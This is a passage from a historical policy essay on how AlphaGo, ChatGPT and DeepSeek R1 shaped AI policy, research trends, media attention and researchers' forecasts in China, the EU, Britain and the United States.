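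Ding's own chronology makes the story harder to believe in its simple form. The table below draws mainly on it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | China launches the Internet Plus policy, which includes AI among its fields |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three ministries issue a five-year plan for robotics |
| May 2016 | The economic planning agency and others issue a three-year plan for Internet Plus and AI |
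| July 2016 | The government names 15 science "megaprojects" for 2030, none of them on AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI |
| February 2017 | "AI 2.0" becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| March 2017 | The premier's annual report mentions AI for the first time |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 8 July 2017 | The government completes the national AI plan |
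| 20 July 2017 | The government releases it |

Ke Jie's defeat in Wuzhen came too late to have prompted China's national AI plan, which was completed only six weeks after the last game. AI was already a megaproject, a status that brings substantial funding, and a Chinese national plan first has to satisfy a long list of ministries. Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, observes in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) that some passages were there only to "soothe ruffled feathers" in the bureaucracy. At most, the match helped with timing and publicity.

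Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 is a more plausible cause, since it left sixteen months for drafting. But if it had made officials rethink their priorities, it is odd that the list of long-term scientific megaprojects they published four months later included quantum communication and neuroscience but not AI. The list may have been too far advanced to change. Even so, the upgrade came seven months after the list, and another event in between may have contributed to it.

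Barack Obama's White House published two reports in October 2016 and a third in December on the future of AI, federal research and the effect of automation on the economy. Americans took little notice of them. In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019), the defence analyst Elsa Kania says that the reports attracted more attention in China, because readers there took them as a sign that Washington was about to launch a national strategy, which it did not do. Many of the reports' ideas then appeared in Chinese plans. Ding told the same publication that Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped after the Lee Sedol match and again after the reports. China's 2017 plan also hints at the reports' influence. Its account of the strategic situation, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), warns that the major developed countries are issuing AI strategies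 and trying to seize the initiative, but does not mention Go.

Much of the national plan's technical content originated in China. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, had been working on a study called "AI 2.0", and Pan, a former vice-president of the academy, set out its ideas in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016). The paper's keywords are big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media, hybrid human-machine intelligence and autonomous systems. The national plan's research priorities for 2020 are the same five, apart from small differences in translation. Pan cited DeepMind's *Nature* paper among his 27 references and was still adding references in December 2016, so Pan's paper does not show that the study predates the Seoul match. It does show that the engineers were not proposing to build a better AlphaGo. Pan bases his case for a new stage of AI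 on the spread of the internet, sensors and large stores of data.

The science ministry also had its own reason to sponsor the proposal. Triolo and Webster, writing in the same brief as Creemers and colleagues, call the plan "clearly driven by" the ministry, whose influence they say was waning. The plan tied AI to nearly every other science programme and created an AI office inside the ministry. Creemers traces the rest to habits of central planning and compares the document to a letter to Santa, with many wishes and little about how to fulfil them other than spending money. DigiChina's translation supports this reading, since the plan's targets for the core AI industry, more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030, are for the industry's size and don't specify state spending. Ding estimated that meeting the 2020 target would require the industry to grow tenfold in three years.

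Kingdon's idea of a policy window fits this well. Internet Plus had made AI an official interest before any match, engineers had a proposal, and a ministry wanted it. The Seoul match probably made senior officials more willing to listen, and the White House reports gave them a foreign rival to point to. The dates fit the reports better than the match, but the match was easier to retell, and a story in which a single shock wakes a nation was useful to many people. In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) drew on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in two Chinese cities, and found that the state and international investors had come to use similar language, while local politics was much more uneven.

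China's plan, in turn, shocked Americans. The day after its release, Axios wrote of an "AI war" and contrasted Beijing's ambitions with the Trump administration's attempts to cut science spending. A race narrative can take hold without a real race if each side believes the other is already racing.

### Reinforcement learning and the bitter lesson

AlphaGo may also have influenced what researchers published. In 2019, Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* analyzed the abstracts of 16,625 AI papers posted to the main preprint site up to November 2018. She found that mentions of reinforcement learning had risen rapidly in the preceding few years, and she named AlphaGo as the turning point. A 2018 paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, also charted a steep rise in reinforcement learning publications.

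AlphaGo was only one cause of the surge in reinforcement learning. DeepMind had caused a stir in December 2013 with a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen, and Google bought the company the next month. *Nature* published that work in February 2015, more than a year before the Seoul match. OpenAI, founded in December 2015, released a free set of practice environments for reinforcement learning in April 2016, which made it much easier for students to enter the field. AI as a whole was also growing quickly. AlphaGo most likely gave students and funders a reason to choose reinforcement learning over other branches of AI.

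Some of the growth rested on shaky results. Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, changing only the random numbers it started from. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average results looked like those of two different algorithms. Many published improvements might therefore have been due to luck. This weakness had not been apparent in Go, where AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol was convincing without error bars.

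The most influential lesson from the match came from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in his short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (March 2019). Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He wrote that researchers keep putting their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then stalls and a simpler method running on faster machines overtakes them. This happened in chess and, twenty years later, in Go, where researchers had made enormous efforts to avoid search by using human understanding of the game. Speech recognition and computer vision followed the same course. Sutton concluded that search and learning were the two methods that kept improving as computing power grew, and that researchers should build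 systems that can make their own discoveries instead of programming in existing human knowledge.

Go gave better evidence than chess had that human knowledge was holding programs back, because DeepMind came close to testing this directly. In October 2017 it announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, starting from random play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way.

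Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days that Sutton's lesson ignored the human ingenuity behind the winning methods. The networks that succeeded at vision work largely because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, and AlphaGo's networks were of this type. Brooks also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old pace. Board games are a favourable case for Sutton, too, because, unlike in most real problems, the rules are exact, the program can play itself millions of times for the price of electricity, and the final score is never in dispute. But the essay was about which methods improve as computing grows, and later results supported that narrower claim. The language models that came next got better mainly by getting bigger, without anyone teaching them grammar. This also matters for policy, because if computing power drives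 ability, a government can use the amount of computing that went into a model as a rough guide to how capable, and how dangerous, it may be.

Hassabis links both AlphaProof and AlphaFold to AlphaGo, but the link to AlphaProof is stronger. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, uses AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search, and Hassabis calls it AlphaGo's most direct descendant. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of a Nobel Prize, benefited more from the confidence and money that followed the match than from AlphaGo's methods.

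### A strong player with blind spots

For people worried about AI safety, the interesting game was the fourth, which AlphaGo lost. It had already beaten Lee, one of the best players alive, but in this game it was losing for eight moves without giving its operators any sign of it. Its policy network had rated Lee's 78th move as very unlikely, and AlphaGo replied badly on move 79. Its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70 per cent at that point, and the estimate collapsed only on move 87, as Hassabis reported during the game.

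Experts had mistaken AlphaGo's brilliant move 37 for an error, and when the program did make an error, its own confidence did not reveal it. Anyone supervising a more capable system with more than a game at stake would need to tell brilliant moves from errors, and could not rely on either the experts or the system to do so. The weakness was not unique to AlphaGo. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent to look for flaws in KataGo, a much stronger Go program built on similar lines, and the opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games with tactics that would not fool a competent amateur. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, learned the trick and used it in 2023 to beat a top program in 14 games out of 15.

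The speed of progress worried some people more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that machines might surpass human ability abruptly, took AlphaGo Zero's three days of training as evidence for that view. The economist Robin Hanson replied that Go is a single narrow task and that success at it is weak evidence of how quickly a machine could become good at everything. Hanson was right that the program was narrow, since it could not design a weapon any more than Deep Blue could, but its success at a board game could not settle Yudkowsky's broader question of how abruptly AI might improve.

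Kania warned the Boston Global Forum that Go's strategy resembles that of war closely enough that success at the game could suggest building AI to make decisions in battle. China's plan did call for AI to support military command, but military planners in several countries had wanted that for years. Go is also a poor model of a battlefield because it has no hidden information.

Hardly any of this reached the policies that followed. South Koreans worried mainly about work, and nearly nine in ten expected the job market to shrink, according to Korea Exposé. The only item in the country's first response that dealt with harm was a private committee to discuss ethics and allay fears about employment. China's plan went further, calling for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable" and setting 2025 as the date for the first AI laws and for a capacity to assess AI's security. Triolo and Webster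 thought this unusually foresighted. Safety research did not depend on the match. Thousands of scientists had signed an open letter on making AI beneficial in January 2015. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known research agenda of 2016, came out three months after Lee's defeat and used a cleaning robot as its main example.

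## ChatGPT and the laws, summits and research that followed, 2022–2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". It had not beaten a champion or passed a test named in advance, but within a year the US president had signed an executive order on AI, the United States and China had both endorsed a declaration on AI's risks, and Britain had founded the first government institute to test advanced models. Deep Blue had prompted no comparable response, and AlphaGo had led to some extra funding in South Korea but few rules. Several of the measures associated with ChatGPT had begun before its release, however, and some have not lasted.

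### What was new about ChatGPT

ChatGPT ran on a language model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. The company first trained the model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. People then wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score answers. It then adjusted the chatbot to score higher through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method also used to train AlphaGo. OpenAI had already published almost the same procedure earlier in 2022 and had sold access to an older model, GPT-3, since 2020.

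The main change with ChatGPT was that anyone could now use such a model for free by typing into a box. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, reports that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, making it the fastest-growing app in history. The legal publisher LexisNexis repeats a lower *New York Times* figure of more than 30 million users after two months. Even on the lower figure, ChatGPT grew far faster than Instagram, which took almost a year to reach 10 million.

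In January 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, one of the few members of Congress with a computer science degree, introduced a resolution on regulating AI. ChatGPT had drafted it from a two-sentence instruction. Unlike Deep Blue, which only played chess, ChatGPT could write verse, school essays and working code, so officials could easily imagine it affecting whatever they were responsible for.

ChatGPT's release showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot, and it created immediate problems for teachers and fraud investigators. But it was poor evidence of whether a stronger successor could help someone carry out a biological attack, which was among the subjects governments discussed a year later.

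### How much attention it drew

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles covered the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The monthly average rose just over sixfold, from 132 to 842, although they call the increase tenfold in their abstract. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so even the sixfold figure could be somewhat too high.

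The coverage also presented AI as a danger more often after ChatGPT's release. Two people each read 200 sentences from before the release and 200 from after it, all of which touched on danger in some way. One reader judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other reader's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase concerned fraud and abuse, or unspecified threats. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change, and a stronger model, GPT-4, was released within the same six months.

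*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that between January 2022 and October 2024, outlets in six countries reported social, economic and environmental risks from AI more often than any other kind, including catastrophe. Right-leaning American outlets put more weight on criminals and other malicious users.

In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) used automated text analysis and close reading to study how speakers framed AI in debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. Americans stressed defence, Singaporeans innovation and the workforce, and Europeans ethical governance. The Swiss said little, mostly about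 regulation.

A comparison of this kind cannot isolate the effect of ChatGPT, because every legislature in the study experienced it at the same time, along with everything else that happened in 2023. The European Parliament was also passing an AI law and would have talked about AI more in any case. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that mentions of AI were already rising in the US Congress and the UK Parliament up to 2020, though they fell in Canada in 2020.

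Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the European Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that its narratives about AI hardly changed after ChatGPT. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of their study from the German research centre CAIS, reports that members continued to describe AI as something that coordinated regulation could govern. This is compatible with the surge in discussion that Suter and colleagues found, since a parliament can repeat the same narratives more often, and agenda-setting research has always been better at predicting which subjects people discuss than what they conclude.

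Attention to AI has lasted longer than Downs's issue-attention cycle would suggest. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examined about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments and found that the share mentioning AI rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in 2026. The data start too late for a comparison with the period before ChatGPT. Of the responses to AI and work that speakers mentioned, 55 per cent were investment and help with adopting AI, and 22 per cent were regulation or restriction.

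#### Who led the debate in Sweden

In Sweden, academics wrote more of the opinion articles on AI than politicians did. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI and judged that 74 were really about it. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided the 74 among themselves and classified each article's core argument as concerning a short-term risk (a concrete present problem, such as biased facial recognition), a long-term risk (a hypothetical or existential one) or no risk.

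The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, and the number about short-term risks grew fastest. Of the 74 articles over the whole period, 31 were about short-term risks, 11 about long-term risks and 32 about neither. Academics wrote 31 of the 74. No politician or computer scientist wrote about a long-term risk. Mathematicians, philosophers and economists wrote most of the academics' articles on long-term risks, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

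The sample is small, and it seems that only one person classified each article, so there is no measure of how often the three researchers would have agreed. The study gives the number of articles by politicians as 14 in one place and 12 in another. One of the researchers had co-written two of the articles, though a colleague classified those. The finding that academics led the debate is still believable, partly because Swedish politicians had less to argue about at home while the law that would bind Sweden was being negotiated in Brussels.

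#### American states

American states had already introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). Early in 2023, LexisNexis found AI bills or resolutions in at least 28 states. A different tracker, using different definitions, found them in at least 17 states in all of 2022. Most of the 2023 proposals would only have set up a task force, commission or agency, and Georgia was the only state that had enacted anything.

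Attention to AI may also have made agreement harder. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied laws passed in three states. They found broad support from both parties, partly because neither yet had a settled position on AI. Cooperation narrowed after 2022, as AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties and lobbyists became better organised. They have less evidence for the later period and do not single out ChatGPT as the cause.

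### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

According to the drafts, European Union governments agreed on a first version of the rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT twelve days before ChatGPT was released, though people often describe the rules as a response to it.

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its intended use, with strict requirements for *high-risk* uses, such as sorting job applications, and light ones or none for most others. A model that can do many things has no single intended use, so it fitted this scheme badly. In the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, a draft from late 2021 would have left such systems largely exempt. The governments then changed direction. On 17 May 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, they discussed a text that defined such systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial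 intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

The governments' ambassadors unanimously approved a final version on 18 November 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) defines a general-purpose AI system as one whose provider intends it to perform generally applicable functions, such as question answering and translation. A system that customers might put to a high-risk use would have to meet the high-risk requirements, which the Commission would adapt to general-purpose systems in a further act within 18 months of the law entering into force. Providers would also have to give information to companies that built high-risk products on their systems.

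A large exemption in the text freed providers from these duties if they stated, in good faith, that customers must not use the system for anything high-risk. Companies were already lobbying on the subject. In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, which *Time* magazine later published.

The European Parliament settled its position on the AI Act after ChatGPT's release. Its committees had planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023 but did so in May, and the full Parliament followed in June. Ritchie and colleagues date the act's references to general-purpose AI to that vote, which is correct for the Parliament, but the governments had introduced such references more than a year earlier. More importantly, the Parliament's text placed duties on the makers of the underlying models, whatever customers used them for. In November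 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, and the act entered into force in August 2024.

In the final law, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training material, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the act identifies partly by the computing used in training, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The final law also drops the exemption for providers who merely rule out high-risk uses.

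ChatGPT probably changed the content of the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, which was already on the EU's agenda. One loophole let a provider avoid the duties by adding a sentence to its instructions, and this was hard to defend once millions of people were using ChatGPT for all kinds of tasks. GPT-4 and the open letters of 2023 added to the pressure for change, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Similarly, drafts of the American education act existed before Sputnik, and the launch changed both their contents and their chances of passing.

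### Letters and testimony, spring 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, but none did. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, and its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. Signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter also asked for new regulators, certification of AI systems and rules on liability for harm.

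The letter had more effect on politicians. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in the House of Commons when he argued that companies should have to show their systems are safe. One signatory, the investor Ian Hogarth, had also written publicly against rushing to build highly capable AI, and the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce three months after the letter.

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety rules. Critics suspected that licences would mainly protect the leading companies from smaller rivals. That Congress ended in January 2025 without creating such an agency. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has a computer science degree, had described part of the difficulty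 earlier in 2023, when he told the *New York Times* that most of his colleagues "do not even know what AI is". In Kingdon's terms, the problem had wide attention, but no bill with a settled coalition behind it was ready.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a second statement on 30 May. The one-sentence statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That month the three executives met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and suggested Britain could lead an international summit.

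### The order, the summit and the institutes

Britain is the clearest case of a government changing its mind. In July 2022 it said that it should regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and leave the job to existing regulators. Its white paper of March 2023 kept that approach and called specific action on models like ChatGPT's premature. The government then announced £100 million for a taskforce, initially meant to build up national capability and spread the use of AI. In June, after the letters and the meeting with the executives, Sunak redirected the taskforce towards safety, with the same budget, and announced a summit. The timing suggests that the warnings from researchers and executives influenced this change more than ChatGPT's release six months earlier.

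A House of Lords committee had already recommended in 2018 that the government hold a summit in London on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019, but nothing came of it. In its report, the committee called the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligence, so ChatGPT and the warnings that followed changed what the proposed summit would be about.

The summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. The non-binding Bletchley Declaration had 29 signatories, including the United States, China and the European Union. It pointed to risks from the most advanced models in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Prime Minister Sunak's team had invited China despite objections from members of his party. Participants also agreed to cooperate on testing models, to commission a regular scientific report on risks and to meet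 again.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit. It covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, among other things. Its best-known provision required American companies to tell the government when they trained a model above a certain scale, which no existing model had clearly reached, and to share the results of safety tests. Parts of the order also had earlier origins, as Congress had asked for guidance on managing AI risks in a law that took effect in January 2021, and officials had circulated drafts of that guidance during 2022. The United States had also restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, which arguably mattered more to the companies building the largest models than anything in the order.

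Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit, and the United States announced its own institute. The British institute was meant to test advanced models so that sudden advances would surprise the government less. Ritchie and colleagues write that its £100 million greatly exceeded American and EU spending on equivalent bodies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it "moves as quickly as a tech startup", though Anthropic had an interest in good relations with it. The institute could test models only if companies gave it access, because Sunak had declined to "rush to regulate".

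At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI were among those that promised to write safety frameworks. China did not sign the governments' declaration there. Britain's Labour Party won the election that July on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing American investment.

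| Response | Date | Under way before ChatGPT? | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Agreed December 2023 | Yes, in a weaker form | Law, with duties since August 2025 |
| Six-month pause | March 2023 | No | Never happened |
| US licensing agency | May 2023 | No bill | Congress did not act on Altman's proposal |
| US executive order | October 2023 | In part | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
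| International summits | November 2023 | Proposed in 2018 | Continuing, with the fourth in New Delhi |
| British and US safety institutes | November 2023 | No | Both exist, under new names |

Whether a measure lasted depended mostly on its legal form. A new president cancelled the executive order on his first day in office, whereas repealing the EU's act would take a new law, agreed by both the Parliament and a majority of governments. The institutes survived, and they had staff and budgets, as Peters and Hogwood's work on American agencies would lead one to expect of survivors.

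### Papers and money

Research moved quickly towards language models. In *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), Zhao and colleagues found that the average number of arXiv preprints with the phrase "large language model" in the title or abstract rose from 0.40 a day before ChatGPT's release to 8.58 a day after it. Some of the rise is probably a change of vocabulary, since researchers had used other names for similar models. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2023), Movva and colleagues analysed 16,979 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that half of the first authors in 2023 were newcomers from other branches of computer science. The number of papers on language models in arXiv's section on computers and society grew twentyfold, so the interest extended to social effects.

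Investors also shifted toward generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Private investment in it reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the previous year's figure, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2024. Private investment in AI as a whole fell, so much of this money was probably diverted from other kinds of AI. One of the largest deals, Microsoft's reported $10 billion for OpenAI, was not simply a reaction to ChatGPT, because the press had reported advanced talks between the two companies in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

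Changes in safety funding are harder to measure, because companies, governments and a few foundations pay for the work and define it differently. The British taskforce's £100 million was probably the largest new public commitment, but it equalled only about 0.5% of private investment in generative AI in 2023. The US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on safe AI systems early that year, partly with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and OpenAI offered $10 million in grants that December. OpenAI also promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

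AI safety research was already growing before ChatGPT. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted about four times as many safety papers in 2022 as in 2017, though they were still only about 2 per cent of AI research. ChatGPT seems to have brought safety researchers more money than they had ever had, and far more to the companies building the models.

### Researchers' forecasts

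Expectations among AI researchers changed suddenly, according to a series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first, which 352 researchers, 21 per cent of those invited, answered in 2016. The surveys define *high-level machine intelligence* as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent pairs three probabilities with years, for instance a 10 per cent chance within some number of years. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent.

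In a 2016 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061. The summer 2022 survey put the date at 2060, as did a separate late-2019 survey that used a similar definition and is described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that when 2,778 researchers were asked the same questions in autumn 2023, the date moved to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

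The larger sample does not seem to explain the jump. Grace and colleagues drew on six publication venues, up from two, but found that this made no notable difference to opinion. Changes in wording do not seem to explain it either, although answers depend heavily on wording. Researchers asked to name a year for each probability gave a median of 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for each year gave 34, which is still lower than the 37 years from both groups combined in 2022. Chance is a more serious worry, since the researchers who ran the 2019 survey saw a shift similar in size, from 2062 to 2076, among a small group they had asked before, and could not distinguish it from chance. But 1,714 people answered this question in 2023, which makes chance a much weaker explanation.

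The surveys cannot show how much of the change in respondents' views was due to ChatGPT, the obvious candidate, rather than to GPT-4, rival chatbots by Google and Anthropic, or the two open letters. Nobody asked respondents why they had changed their minds, and the two rounds did not follow a fixed group of people.

Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average the expected date came forward by only one year, and for 11 tasks it moved later. Most of the tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but even in proportion the shift looks smaller than the drop in the general forecast from 37 years to about 24. The date by which high-level machine intelligence was given a 10 per cent chance of arriving moved two years earlier, to 2027. ChatGPT and its successors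 seem to have changed researchers' general sense of how far AI could go more than their estimates of what it would do next.

The general figures are also unreliable as forecasts. Grace and colleagues got a date of 2116 when they asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, though the two events should be nearly the same. The figures are better read as a record of opinion, and so is the survey's estimate that AI would have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years.

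## DeepSeek R1 and the language of a race, 2025

In the first half of 2025, Britain and the United States took the word "safety" out of their AI institutes' names, and the White House made "global AI dominance" its policy. Most of these changes had origins earlier than DeepSeek R1, the free Chinese model that many people connect with them. R1 rivalled the best American models and caused share prices to fall sharply on 27 January, but the White House had adopted its policy four days earlier. R1 mainly gave a vivid example to people who already wanted competition with China.

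### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek is a laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a *reasoning model*, which is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, rates R1's reasoning as comparable to o1's. DeepSeek let anyone download and modify R1 for free, and it published its training method.

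According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek started from V3, a general language model released a month earlier, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. This stage used no worked examples. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers grew longer as it began to check and correct its own steps. The method was reinforcement learning, as in AlphaGo, applied to another field where results are easy to judge. The first version sometimes mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added some readable examples and more training to produce R1.

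### What the $5.6 million covered

The training cost that newspapers quoted for R1 was the cost of V3. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates it as 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, or $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this excluded earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and, because it was based on a rental price, does not show what the company spent on its chips. Nor did it include R1's extra training, which DeepSeek later put at only about $294,000.

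The calculation is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's published size and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours. The comparisons were less sound. Some people compared the cost of one training run with whole companies' budgets, or with the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained two years earlier for an estimated $50 million to $100 million.

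Other models from 2024 are a fairer comparison for V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips and for comparable or worse results. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. He was defending his company's spending, but his figure and Meta's both suggest that V3 was several times cheaper to train than its American rivals, not a hundred times cheaper.

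### The market fall and the "Sputnik moment"

V3's cost had been public for a month before investors reacted to it. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. That day Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17 per cent. The company lost $593 billion in value, more than double the previous one-day record on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, technology companies would buy fewer.

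In Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*, Alice Han gave the usual reply that cheaper AI would increase the demand for computing. She expected this to happen in the same way that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal, as the economist William Jevons observed in 1865. Nvidia's share price soon rose, which supported her view, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

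The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had already called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. On the day of the fall, President Trump told House Republicans that R1's release should be "a wake-up call for our industries" and that cheaper AI could be "very much a positive development", according to The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek ‘wake-up call’ for US tech giants*.

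Schumer (2025), the leader of the Senate Democrats, spoke of "today's announcement from China", although R1 had come out a week earlier. Like most people outside the field, he treated the reaction to the model as the news. He also told the Senate that DeepSeek was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress, before R1 existed.

Others rejected the Sputnik comparison. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* quoted the Republican senator Mike Rounds, who thought the United States was "on the right track". CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* pointed out that three other Chinese laboratories had announced models to rival o1 at about the same time, so R1 was part of a broader advance. Han, like Kai-Fu Lee, thought the comparison suited AlphaGo. Congress also passed nothing like the education act that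 followed the 1957 launch.

### Did R1 turn policy towards competition?

The table lists the main steps in the change of policy, all in 2025.

| Date | Step | Origin before the market fall | Possible link to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes Biden's order on AI | The 2024 Republican platform promised it | None |
| 23 January | US order on "global AI dominance" | Signed four days earlier | None |
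| 9–11 February | New investment pledges by France and the EU | Some of the plans | Competition in general |
| 10–11 February | AI Action Summit in Paris | France chose the name in 2024 | Little, beyond the mood |
| 14 February | Britain renames its institute | A growth plan from mid-January | A promise to test models from anywhere |
| 3 June | United States renames its institute | Trump's new policy | A duty to assess foreign models |
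| 23 July | US AI Action Plan | Trump ordered it on 23 January | Tests of Chinese models, support for open ones |

The January order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), required officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to submit an action plan within 180 days. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that DeepSeek seemed to have blindsided the administration, so its officials probably did not write the order with R1 in mind. The change of president explains the change in American policy much better than R1 does.

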